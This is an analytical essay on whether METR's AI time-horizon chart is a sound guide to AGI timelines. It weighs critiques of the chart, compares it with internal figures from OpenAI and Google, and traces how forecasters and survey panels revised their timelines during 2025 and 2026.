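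There are still some reasons to trust METR. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work, and Bot Mutiny notes that it disclosed a conflict of interest: one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR also published an unwelcome finding. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. However, trusting METR to be honest doesn't settle how to interpret the data, and METR says that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure about that.

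After a twofold speed-up, growth could follow a new, steeper straight line rather than a curve that keeps steepening. When Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had accelerated, it compared seven shapes of trend, including one with separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models and others that steepen continuously. Whether the trend keeps steepening determines what happens after the next year or two, and it depends on whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than new ideas get harder to find.

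An appendix to Whitfill and colleagues' paper contains the pieces for a rough calculation. It adds research labour $L$, with a weight of $\alpha$, to the equation for algorithmic efficiency:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}\left(E^{1-\alpha}L^{\alpha}\right)^{\lambda}$$

Suppose that AI does all the research and that $L$ rises in proportion to $A$, because more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. With experimental compute held fixed, the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $A^{\alpha\lambda-\beta}$. If $\alpha\lambda/\beta$ is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and the line on the log plot curves upward without any new chips. If it is below 1, growth slows as $A$ rises, and the line flattens.

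Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates for OpenAI of about 0.67 for $\alpha$ and 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$, which multiply to 0.64. With those values, lasting exponential growth would still need growing compute. But if researchers could work around the shortage of compute for experiments, so that only labour mattered, the product would be 0.95, close enough to 1 that the true value could be above it if the estimate is slightly off. The product would also be higher if AI researchers became more capable as well as more numerous. Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to rule out either outcome.

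METR looked for bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration within 12 months, such as limits on algorithms, data or compute, and saw no evidence of a significant one. It isn't confident in that finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic shared more information. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the finding. Mowshowitz thinks the result removes a reason for doubt, and writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Todd, who extended Anthropic's internal figures for the share of its research that Claude leads and got near-full automation by the end of 2027. That trendline has a much shorter history than METR's, and it must flatten because the share can't exceed 100%. The last few percent could take much longer than the trend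 suggests if they are the tasks that are hardest for AI.

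## Does the line measure what a timeline depends on?

If METR's line continues, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, models will reach a 50% horizon of one working month in May 2027. That milestone would indicate AGI only if human time is a fair measure of difficulty for an AI, METR's tasks resemble real work, success half the time is enough, and results on software carry over to other fields. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, an essay from May 2025, defines AGI as AI that can replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. It concludes that METR's study provides little evidence about when AGI will arrive, beyond some evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

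Critics dispute all four conditions, and some of their objections would change a forecast far more than others. If horizons on the work that matters are shorter than METR's by a constant factor $k$, and horizons double every $D$ months, the forecast date moves back by

$$D \cdot \log_2 k$$

If horizons on real work stay at a tenth of METR's and both double every 3.6 months, real work reaches a given horizon only a year later. If the gap widens as models improve, horizons on real work double more slowly than METR's, and the forecast date can move by many years.

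### Is human time a measure of difficulty?

Marcus and Davis object to the labels on METR's vertical axis, and they also think the axis itself "simply doesn't make much sense". GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, but they think one could assemble a reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering tasks averaging 30 seconds, and another averaging 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each right. They also ask where songwriting belongs on the axis, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade.

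They are right about individual tasks. Counting the words in a long book would take a person days, but simple programs have done it almost perfectly for decades. But METR's method only needs human time to predict success on average. METR's March 2025 post reported that then-current models succeeded almost every time on tasks that take people less than four minutes, and less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours. Human time would not separate successes from failures so well if it were a meaningless measure. It predicts success less well over narrow ranges, as Fithian found for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes.

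The argument about GPT-4 still holds despite this reply, because a model's horizon depends on the set of tasks used to measure it. The two sets that Marcus and Davis imagine would put GPT-4's horizon at 30 seconds or at 20 minutes, a 40-fold difference that equals 5.3 doublings, or 19 months at the latest doubling rate. But Marcus and Davis go too far when they conclude that the graph can't support any predictions, because a line for one set of tasks can still predict progress on similar tasks, even if its starting height is arbitrary.

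In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues more generally that to say how fast AI is improving, we need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. He thinks no such scale exists for AI capability. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

This is a serious problem for claims that progress has doubled in speed, but less so for forecasts of dates. If horizons always rise with capability, a model reaches a given horizon on the same day it reaches the corresponding capability, however unevenly the axis is spaced. The forecaster still has to know which horizon corresponds to AGI and have some reason to expect horizons in particular to keep growing steadily.

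### Who set the human times?

In *Against the METR graph*, written for Transformer, Nathan Witkin objects to how METR timed people. METR recruited 140 engineers, mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and the engineers made 563 attempts at its HCAST tasks. The time-horizon study used 286 successful attempts at 97 of the tasks, about three per task. Witkin calls it unscientific to generalise to all software engineers from so few people drawn from one social network.

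He also suspects that the times are too long, because METR paid $50 to $100 an hour, which rewarded slow work. But METR also paid everyone who succeeded a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time for the task, and paid the fastest person a further bonus of their full rate multiplied by that average. On a four-hour task, someone earning $100 an hour would gain $100 by taking an extra hour, but would lose $400 if the delay cost them first place. With about three people per task, the incentives to work slowly and quickly roughly cancel out on average.

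The small sample makes the horizons imprecise but has little effect on a forecast. Even the 2.3-fold shift that ErnestScribbler calculated for a systematic error in the human times changes a forecast by only about four months if horizons keep doubling at the latest rate.

Contamination, where models have seen the answers in training, could be a bigger problem. Witkin reports that about a third of the HCAST tasks have public solutions. He traced 35 of the 46 task families that METR used and found 11 with public solutions and another 10 whose tasks were public. If newer models have memorised more of these solutions than older ones did, the trendline is too steep. Horizons on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks doubled at about the same rate as on METR's tasks, which is evidence against contamination as the main explanation for METR's trend, though some of the cyber tasks may be public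 too.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

Kwa and colleagues list five ways in which METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. A program can score every task. No task involves other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource. A single mistake rarely does much harm, and the environment rarely changes unless the AI changes it.

Kwa and colleagues broke these differences down into 16 "messiness factors" and scored every task that takes a person at least a minute. None scored above 8 out of 16. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

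Models did worse on the messier tasks. Witkin thinks METR's main result should have been the graph for the messier half, which covers only the longer tasks and shows success rates no higher than 30%. That 30% reflects length as well as messiness, because the models of early 2025 also did poorly on long tasks that were less messy.

METR replies that success rates rose at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks. If that holds generally, messiness delays the forecast date without changing the doubling time. The comparison can't show whether it does, because the task suite contains nothing as messy as writing a paper.

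At the other extreme, METR's horizons may understate what agents can do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra describes 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours each. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents have also written a web browser and a C compiler from very exact specifications, work that would take a person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but Cotra says the agents did better than a naive reading of their horizons would suggest.

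METR has also tested AI agents on a real research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Over two years, the volunteers cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. It then estimated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the model and a person would achieve the same improvement.

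The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. METR estimates that people need around 16 hours of work for each 1%. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed, $3,300 would buy 22 hours of human work, but this isn't a time horizon because the budget also has to cover computing costs. A computer can check the result of the speedrun, yet the models still struggled to find good ideas. The maintainer judged that about 70% of their ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original.

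### How much does reliability delay the date?

Marcus argued in May 2026 that reliability is the main problem with generative AI, and that a graph of 50% success does not address it "at all". Fox points out in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the chart for 80% success is still exponential.

If that remains true at every success rate, requiring higher reliability only adds a delay. The table shows the delay between the first model to complete tasks of a given length half the time and a later model that would complete them more reliably. It uses the shape of the curve METR first fitted to Claude Opus 4.5.

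| Success rate | Doublings needed | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.4 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 95% | 7.3 | 2.2 years | 4.2 years |
| 99% | 11.3 | 3.4 years | 6.6 years |

Someone who requires 99% reliability would therefore need to add more than three years to a date from the 50% line, even at the fast rate. The last two rows are rough, because METR has too few tasks to measure success rates that high. All the rows also assume that the curve keeps its shape. If models get better at long tasks but keep failing the same share of short ones, the curve becomes shallower and the delay grows. Marcus made a similar point when he wrote that without data at 95% or 99%, we don't know that the curves for those success rates will keep rising.

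### From software to other fields

Marcus also doubted that progress on software would carry over to other work. He guessed that Claude Mythos Preview would complete under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of online work. But METR had already found a 40- to 100-fold gap between its main tasks and visual computer use. At 3.6 months per doubling, closing that gap would take 19 to 24 months.

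Differences in growth rate could matter much more. Doubling times on the nine other benchmarks ranged from 2.5 to 17 months, with a median of about four. Suppose AI has a two-hour horizon in two fields today. If the horizon doubles every four months in one field, it reaches one working month in just over two years, while a field with a 17-month doubling time takes nine years. If AGI means matching people at most cognitive work, its date depends heavily on the slower fields. These rates are rough, so the nine years is only an illustration.

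People with short timelines reply that if AI automates AI research first, the resulting systems could speed up progress in every other field, so the date would depend mainly on software and research. METR's tasks are much closer to that work than to nursing or law. On this view, the chart's usefulness for forecasting timelines depends on whether it predicts how well AI does real AI research.

### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

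Naam tries to answer that question with figures from inside the companies. He first infers the horizons the chart would lead us to expect from the newest models, using their ECI scores because METR's January suite couldn't measure their horizons reliably. The conversion is possible because the ECI has risen in a straight line while horizons have doubled regularly, so each doubling corresponds to a fixed number of ECI points. At 14 points a year and 3.6 months per doubling, that is about 4.2 points.

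Naam then compares the results with the companies' internal horizons at 80% success. The expected horizon for these models is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, which he takes from the Gemini 4 Argon model card. The curve in "AI 2027" gives ratios of 111 and 114. Naam also puts the frontier on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

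The ratio of 33 is more plausible than the ratio of 133. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour in February. Doubling every 3.6 months would have taken the frontier to about four hours by September. Reaching 26.7 hours by then would have required doubling every month and a half. The expected value of four hours differs from OpenAI's figure by a factor of about 20.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a partial check on the internal figures. OpenAI estimated how long its researchers' tasks would take a person and how often agents completed them on their own. The top half of the table gives its results. The bottom half comes from drawing a curve like METR's through each month's two success rates, with the tasks placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a log scale.

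| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October estimate of 16 minutes for the 80% horizon is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios. But when a curve through two points is extended this far, small changes in the data can change the estimate a lot. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would hardly have changed.

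An average also hides large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

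### Are the horizons defined alike?

METR and OpenAI measure slightly different things. METR gives every model a fixed set of tasks and times people on most of them. OpenAI looks at the tasks its researchers chose to give agents, and both the length of each task and its success are estimates. METR usually uses a program to check whether the agent passed, while OpenAI counts tasks that agents completed without human help.

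METR and OpenAI may also be counting different people's hours. METR's contractors start a task with little background. When Kwa and colleagues tried a few real tasks from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know the project, OpenAI would give a much shorter time for the same task than METR would. Dividing Naam's ratio of 33 by 5 to 18 would reduce the gap to about two- to sevenfold.

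That would make METR's chart a better measurement than Naam's title, "The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong", suggests. It wouldn't make the chart a better guide to automation, though, because an AI that takes over a researcher's job has to replace someone who knows the project. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI says its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

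Naam also responds to three objections, which affect his figures differently. The first is that the ECI may be the wrong index. The index would have to be very wrong to explain the whole gap, since a 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or 21 ECI points, which is a year and a half of frontier progress.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. A lead can't affect the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with its own internal results. It could mean that Anthropic's agents do better at real research, but Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's. METR found that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that this finding relies on scores on well-specified tests, so it doesn't show whether the agents do better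 at real research.

The last objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to make an unworkable idea work, or to use data it isn't allowed to open. METR's suite should contain few such tasks, since people have completed most of its tasks. If 10% of OpenAI's tasks in each group were impossible, the implied 80% horizon on the rest would be about 26 minutes instead of 16. If 20% were impossible, it would be about 44 minutes, which would shrink the gap from 33-fold to about 12-fold. This objection therefore explains a good part of the gap only if impossible tasks are common.

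### Is the gap widening?

Naam says that the gap between real work and the forecasts is growing every month, which would matter more for timelines than the gap's current size. OpenAI's results strongly support him at 80% success, where the implied horizon barely changed between March and October. At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months. That is slower than METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months but faster than its original estimate of seven months, so the horizon on real research tasks has also grown exponentially.

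Changes in the tasks researchers give agents could hide some of the progress. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If the new tasks were harder, success rates rose less than ability did. The article also reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's own version of the ECI since August 2025. At 4.2 points per doubling, that is a doubling about every three months, compared with five months for the researchers' tasks.

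The projected date depends heavily on these details. If OpenAI's own trend continues, with the 50% horizon doubling every five months from 2.2 hours in October 2026, the horizon will reach one working month in about May 2029, two years later than on METR's line. The same calculation at 80% success gives 2041, but it would give 2032 if agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%. Two measurements seven months apart aren't enough to project a date at 80% success, but the 2029 date is a reason not to read METR's 2027 as a forecast for real research.

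### METR's tests of judgement

METR's update of 20 November 2026 used longer tasks and tried to measure some of what the original chart left out. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report from The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If a week is their 50% horizon, it is about 18 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's results for October, a gap equal to 15 months of progress at METR's latest rate.

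The results on judgement were much weaker. When designing evaluations, no model produced anything that METR's staff found useful. This is a small part of AI research, but METR's researchers do this work themselves and are well placed to judge it. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks.

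There are signs of improvement even here. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 design evaluations at a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". The bar presumably sits below actual usefulness, since METR's staff found no design useful. (Faisal's article says that no model cleared the bar on work that needs judgement, which is hard to square with the result for Opus 5.5.)

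One reason for the difference may be that developers can train models most easily on problems with checkable answers, whereas confirming that a research direction was a good choice can take a long time. Skills learned on checkable problems may still carry over to other work, and people who expect AGI soon are betting that enough of them will.

METR's ratings can't yet show how quickly that is happening. Going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is progress, but the labels only rank performance, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. So if someone's definition of AGI includes choosing research directions well, they have no measured trend to extrapolate for that part of the work.

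## Have the charts changed people's timelines?

A chart can change when people expect AGI even if it is a poor guide to AGI. To tell whether a chart has changed someone's timeline, we need their timeline from before and after they saw it, and some reason to think the chart caused the change. A few forecasters have published most of this information. Surveys of experts give weaker evidence, and the one experiment on the public with published results used written forecasts instead of a chart.

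### The AI Futures Project

The "AI 2027" forecasters have left the best record of how the charts affected their timelines. Their model uses METR's time horizons to predict when there will be an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. If the time horizons on METR's chart double faster, the model calculates an earlier date. The forecasters then adjust the result using their own judgement.

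At the end of December 2025 the group moved its dates later. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and that his own forecast was around 2030. METR had published its record result for Claude Opus 4.5 that month, so a new high on the chart doesn't always lead its closest readers to predict earlier dates.

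AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) instead moved its dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. They called METR's trend flawed but still "the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation". Both had previously estimated that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

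Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that he thinks an Automated Coder needs, from three years of work to one. A simple extrapolation gives a rough idea of how much each change mattered. Three working years is about 12.3 doublings from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of a little over an hour, which would take 5.6 years at 5.5 months per doubling. Changing only the doubling time shortens that by 18 months, changing only the requirement shortens it by 9, and changing both shortens it by about 25. The doubling time therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the change. The group's real model is more complicated, and Kokotajlo's median moved by only about a year and a half, so the extrapolation is useful for comparing the two changes but not for estimating dates.

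The lower requirement came from how impressive Kokotajlo found Claude Opus 4.6, which the chart doesn't show. The group also cited the annualised revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had reached more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Another reason was that some researchers at AI companies kept predicting automated AI research even sooner than the group did.

One part of the April update is unusually good evidence that the chart itself influenced the forecasters. In January, METR's larger task suite had cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 5.4 months to 4.3. Kokotajlo and Lifland made almost the same change to their own estimates, citing the faster trend on the new suite as one reason. Changing the tasks didn't make any model more capable, so to the extent that the new suite moved their estimates, they were responding to a change in measurement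 alone. But they also cited newer models and further analysis of their own, and didn't say how much each contributed.

By August the group relied less on the chart. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described "huge weaknesses" in using time horizons this way. Nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder, and forecasters disagree strongly about how far the trend will bend upward. So the group added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift (how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it).

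In its simplest version, the uplift method assumes that the gain over working without AI, $u - 1$, doubles at a steady rate. If it doubles every $D$ months, the wait for an Automated Coder is

$$D \cdot \log_2\left(\frac{u_{\text{AC}} - 1}{u_{\text{now}} - 1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at present and 20 for an Automated Coder, with uplift doubling every 5 months. That makes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

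All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. Naam criticizes well-known forecasts of an AI takeoff for often resting on METR's data, but if METR's horizons turned out to be a bad guide to real work, the group would still have two other reasons for its dates. However, the uplift method relies partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated how much AI helped them, and Kokotajlo's team thinks the staff probably overestimated.

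The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. By this they mean AI so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without it. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030.

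| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Evidence the group stressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | progress slower than in "AI 2027" |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | METR's faster doubling time, new models |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | coding uplift, revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

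The biggest influence in November was METR's report that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. The group inferred from it that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

A trend chart played a direct part, though it wasn't the time-horizon chart. METR's central measurement was the slope of a line through Anthropic's version of the ECI, and Lifland and colleagues used more trendlines to turn the result into dates. They get a Superhuman AI Researcher in mid-2028 by extending the trend in uplift reported by Anthropic's staff, and in late 2027 by extending the trend in the share of research tasks at each level of automation.

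Zvi Mowshowitz, who covered the reaction in *Quickly, There's No Time*, was puzzled that people needed the report. "Are you this sensitive to the exact set of points on the AECI graph?" he asked, referring to Anthropic's index. He thought they should have believed Anthropic and OpenAI months earlier. He notes that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's report, already included an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up. Because METR had inside access, the forecasters may have been responding to its judgement as much as to the trend line. Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his timelines, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

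### How a rising chart can push a timeline later

In his August 2025 post on GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that horizons were growing somewhat faster than before. Yet he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and his probability that it would do so by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

He did this because he had thought progress in 2025 might be even faster. He had seen reasonably strong arguments that companies' larger training runs could bring eight-hour horizons at 50% success by August, but GPT-5 reached only about two and a quarter hours. When that jump didn't happen, he expected horizons to double every 170 days, which would put a one-month horizon at 80% success four years away. Reaching it by the start of 2028 would require doubling every 96 days, which he gave about a 25%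 chance. Even then, he expected a substantial gap between completing such tasks and automating all of AI research.

Greenblatt saw a reason to move the 2033 figure in the other direction, since another year of steady growth made him more confident in extending the trend over a long period. But he thought the lack of a jump outweighed this.

The same data point can therefore move two careful readers in opposite directions. When METR reports a two-hour horizon, a reader who expected eight hours should become less confident in very short timelines, while one who expected progress to stop at one hour should become more confident. We can't infer from a rise in the chart whether its readers' timelines will get shorter or longer unless we know what they expected.

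Greenblatt's next revision went the other way. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives the main reasons. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 performed well above his expectations, and Claude Opus 4.6 then exceeded them again. METR's 50% horizons had doubled roughly every three and a half months in 2025. He had also seen demonstrations of AI completing very large programming tasks whose results were easy to check. The influence of METR's trend is hard to separate from that of the other reasons because METR's new data points came from the same models that impressed him.

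A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* tried to work out how much of the change in Greenblatt's timeline came from the chart. Assuming that 80% horizons double every 125 days, the commenter projected that AI would reach one-month tasks in February 2029, only about six months sooner than in Greenblatt's August post. Greenblatt's timeline now appeared shorter than at the start of 2025, so the chart seemed to explain only some of the change. In the same exchange, Greenblatt conceded that his views weren't very stable on reflection, which is a reason to be cautious about precise medians from any forecaster.

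Other writers name the chart as a reason for their timeline without saying what they believed before. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He writes that METR's graph and several related benchmarks suggest AI will reach human-level performance near the early end of that range. He allows for later dates mostly because of things the graph can't show, such as a shortage of computing power or AI's lack of lasting memory. The chart therefore helps justify his 25% chance of AGI by 2027, but we can't tell whether he would have given a lower chance without it.

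### Expert panels

Surveys cover more people but record less about their reasons. The most useful one for this question is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers collected from 20 April to 11 May 2026, including forecasts of METR's measurements.

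When the survey began, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Participants predicted how long it would be by the end of 2026 and in what year it would reach eight hours. The table gives their median answers and the doubling times these imply, taking each predicted year at its midpoint.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
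| Implied doubling time until then | 7 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| Year the horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Implied doubling time after 2026 | 34 months | 15 months | 89 months |

For the rest of 2026, all three groups predicted roughly what METR's original seven-month trend would give. After that, their answers imply a sharp slowdown, though the chart's trendline is straight. The medians come from separate questions and may not reflect any one person's view, and some participants may have just picked a round year. Still, the pattern suggests that people accept the trendline for the next few months but don't extend it much further.

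The short-term forecasts soon looked too low. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Even if horizons doubled only every seven months from then on, they would reach eight hours by early 2027, about three years earlier than the experts forecast.

They thought AGI was much further off. The institute defined it as an affordable AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Experts gave a median probability of 80% that most panelists would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts thus expect about 20 years between AI reliably completing eight-hour software tasks and AGI, so a faster rise in the chart might not bring their AGI date forward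 by much.

Participants may expect AGI to exist before that date, because they predicted when a majority of the panel would say that it exists. The forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the panel's use of questions about what its members will say.

The panel also allows a rare before-and-after comparison. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, participants rated how much impact AI will have by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, but barely changed among the public, from 7.18 to 7.25. Over the same period, METR's record 50% horizon rose from about two hours to about 16 hours. Most participants' second ratings were within one point of their first,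 while 15% of participants raised their rating by more than that and 11% lowered it by more than that.

These changes are small given that the horizon rose eightfold. But the question was about AI's impact, not when it would arrive, and the institute did not attribute the changes to METR's chart. People who already expected horizons to keep doubling would also have had little reason to change their answers.

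Earlier surveys show that expert timelines can shorten substantially without METR's chart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the median date for human-level machine intelligence in one series of surveys fell from 2061 in a 2018 paper to 2047 in 2023, two years before METR published its chart. The review leaves open whether experts were responding to evidence or following an old habit of predicting that AGI is about 15 to 25 years away.

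If forecasters had relied heavily on trendlines, they should have predicted recent progress closely, or at least as well as the lines did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders mostly overestimated it, by a little. Todd's own published figures for where the trend would lead by the end of 2026 were also too low. So people can underestimate progress even when they follow a trendline.

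### Metaculus

Anyone can update a prediction on the forecasting platform Metaculus at any time, so a new point on METR's chart could affect its forecasts within days. Between August 2025 and July 2026, METR's longest time horizon rose about eightfold, but the median Metaculus forecast for when a "weakly general AI" will appear moved later, to August 2028. If the chart led forecasters to predict earlier dates, other influences more than offset its effect.

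Part of the explanation may be that the question requires a system to pass a set of specific tests, including a demanding Turing test and the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. A model could complete week-long programming tasks without anyone having tried it on all of those tests. Forecasters also have to drop dates that pass without a qualifying system, which moves the median later even if they think AI is progressing well.

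Metaculus has a stricter question about general AI that includes robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that robotics is lagging, which could make this milestone harder to reach than automating remote work. But the definition doesn't require the ability to do long tasks, which is what METR measures. 80,000 Hours also thinks that Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI. Many of them have probably known METR's chart from the start, so they would learn less from a single new point than a newcomer would.

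### The general public

Most polls of the public record what people think at one moment, so they can't show whether anyone changed their mind. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, surveyed 1,026 people in Sweden about six possible developments, including AGI, mass unemployment and superintelligent AI that nobody can control. Agreement was strongest about medicine, where 82.6% expected AI to bring breakthroughs. The survey gives a baseline for public opinion around the time METR's chart appeared.

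An experiment that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran in March 2024, a year before METR's chart, comes closest to testing how forecasts affect the public. They surveyed 2,440 American adults, according to ScienceBlog. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, three randomly chosen groups read a short text in which experts predicted that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A fourth group read no date.

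The dates had little effect. ScienceBlog reports that people thought automation might come a bit sooner, but most didn't change their minds about when it would affect them or what the government should do. People who read that the breakthroughs were imminent were not significantly more alarmed than people given distant dates. Menon concluded that Americans' beliefs about the risks of automation are "stubborn".

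This is good evidence about the effect of reading a date, because random assignment rules out most other explanations for the differences between groups. It's weaker evidence about charts. To believe a text, people have to trust unnamed experts, whereas they can draw their own conclusions from the data in a chart. They might find a chart more convincing, or they might not understand it, as happened with the log charts in the Covid-19 experiments. A single text also can't reproduce the effect of seeing the same chart many times over a year.

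More evidence may come from *Anticipating AI*, a randomised trial on beliefs about technological progress and people's decisions about what to learn. It was due to run from July 2025 to the end of September 2026. The researchers have kept the design confidential so that participants can't learn it, and they haven't yet made public whether any treatment involves a trend chart.

### Why a change after a new point isn't enough

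A new model can change people's timelines in several ways at once. METR tests it and adds a point to the chart, journalists write about it, the company's revenue grows, and millions of people try it. Someone who shortens their timeline that month may be responding to any of these.

Rob Wiblin, whose interview with Beth Barnes helped introduce METR's chart, changed his mind about AI progress in early 2026. According to Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C.*, Wiblin had concluded that AI was in a slump, but about two months later he decided that Claude Opus 4.5 had been a key breakthrough. His evidence included programmers who had begun to trust AI agents over December, Anthropic's extremely fast revenue growth and METR's chart. Any of the three might have been enough to change his mind. Twyman, who says he is no expert on the chart, drew from it the simpler lesson "that direction is up."

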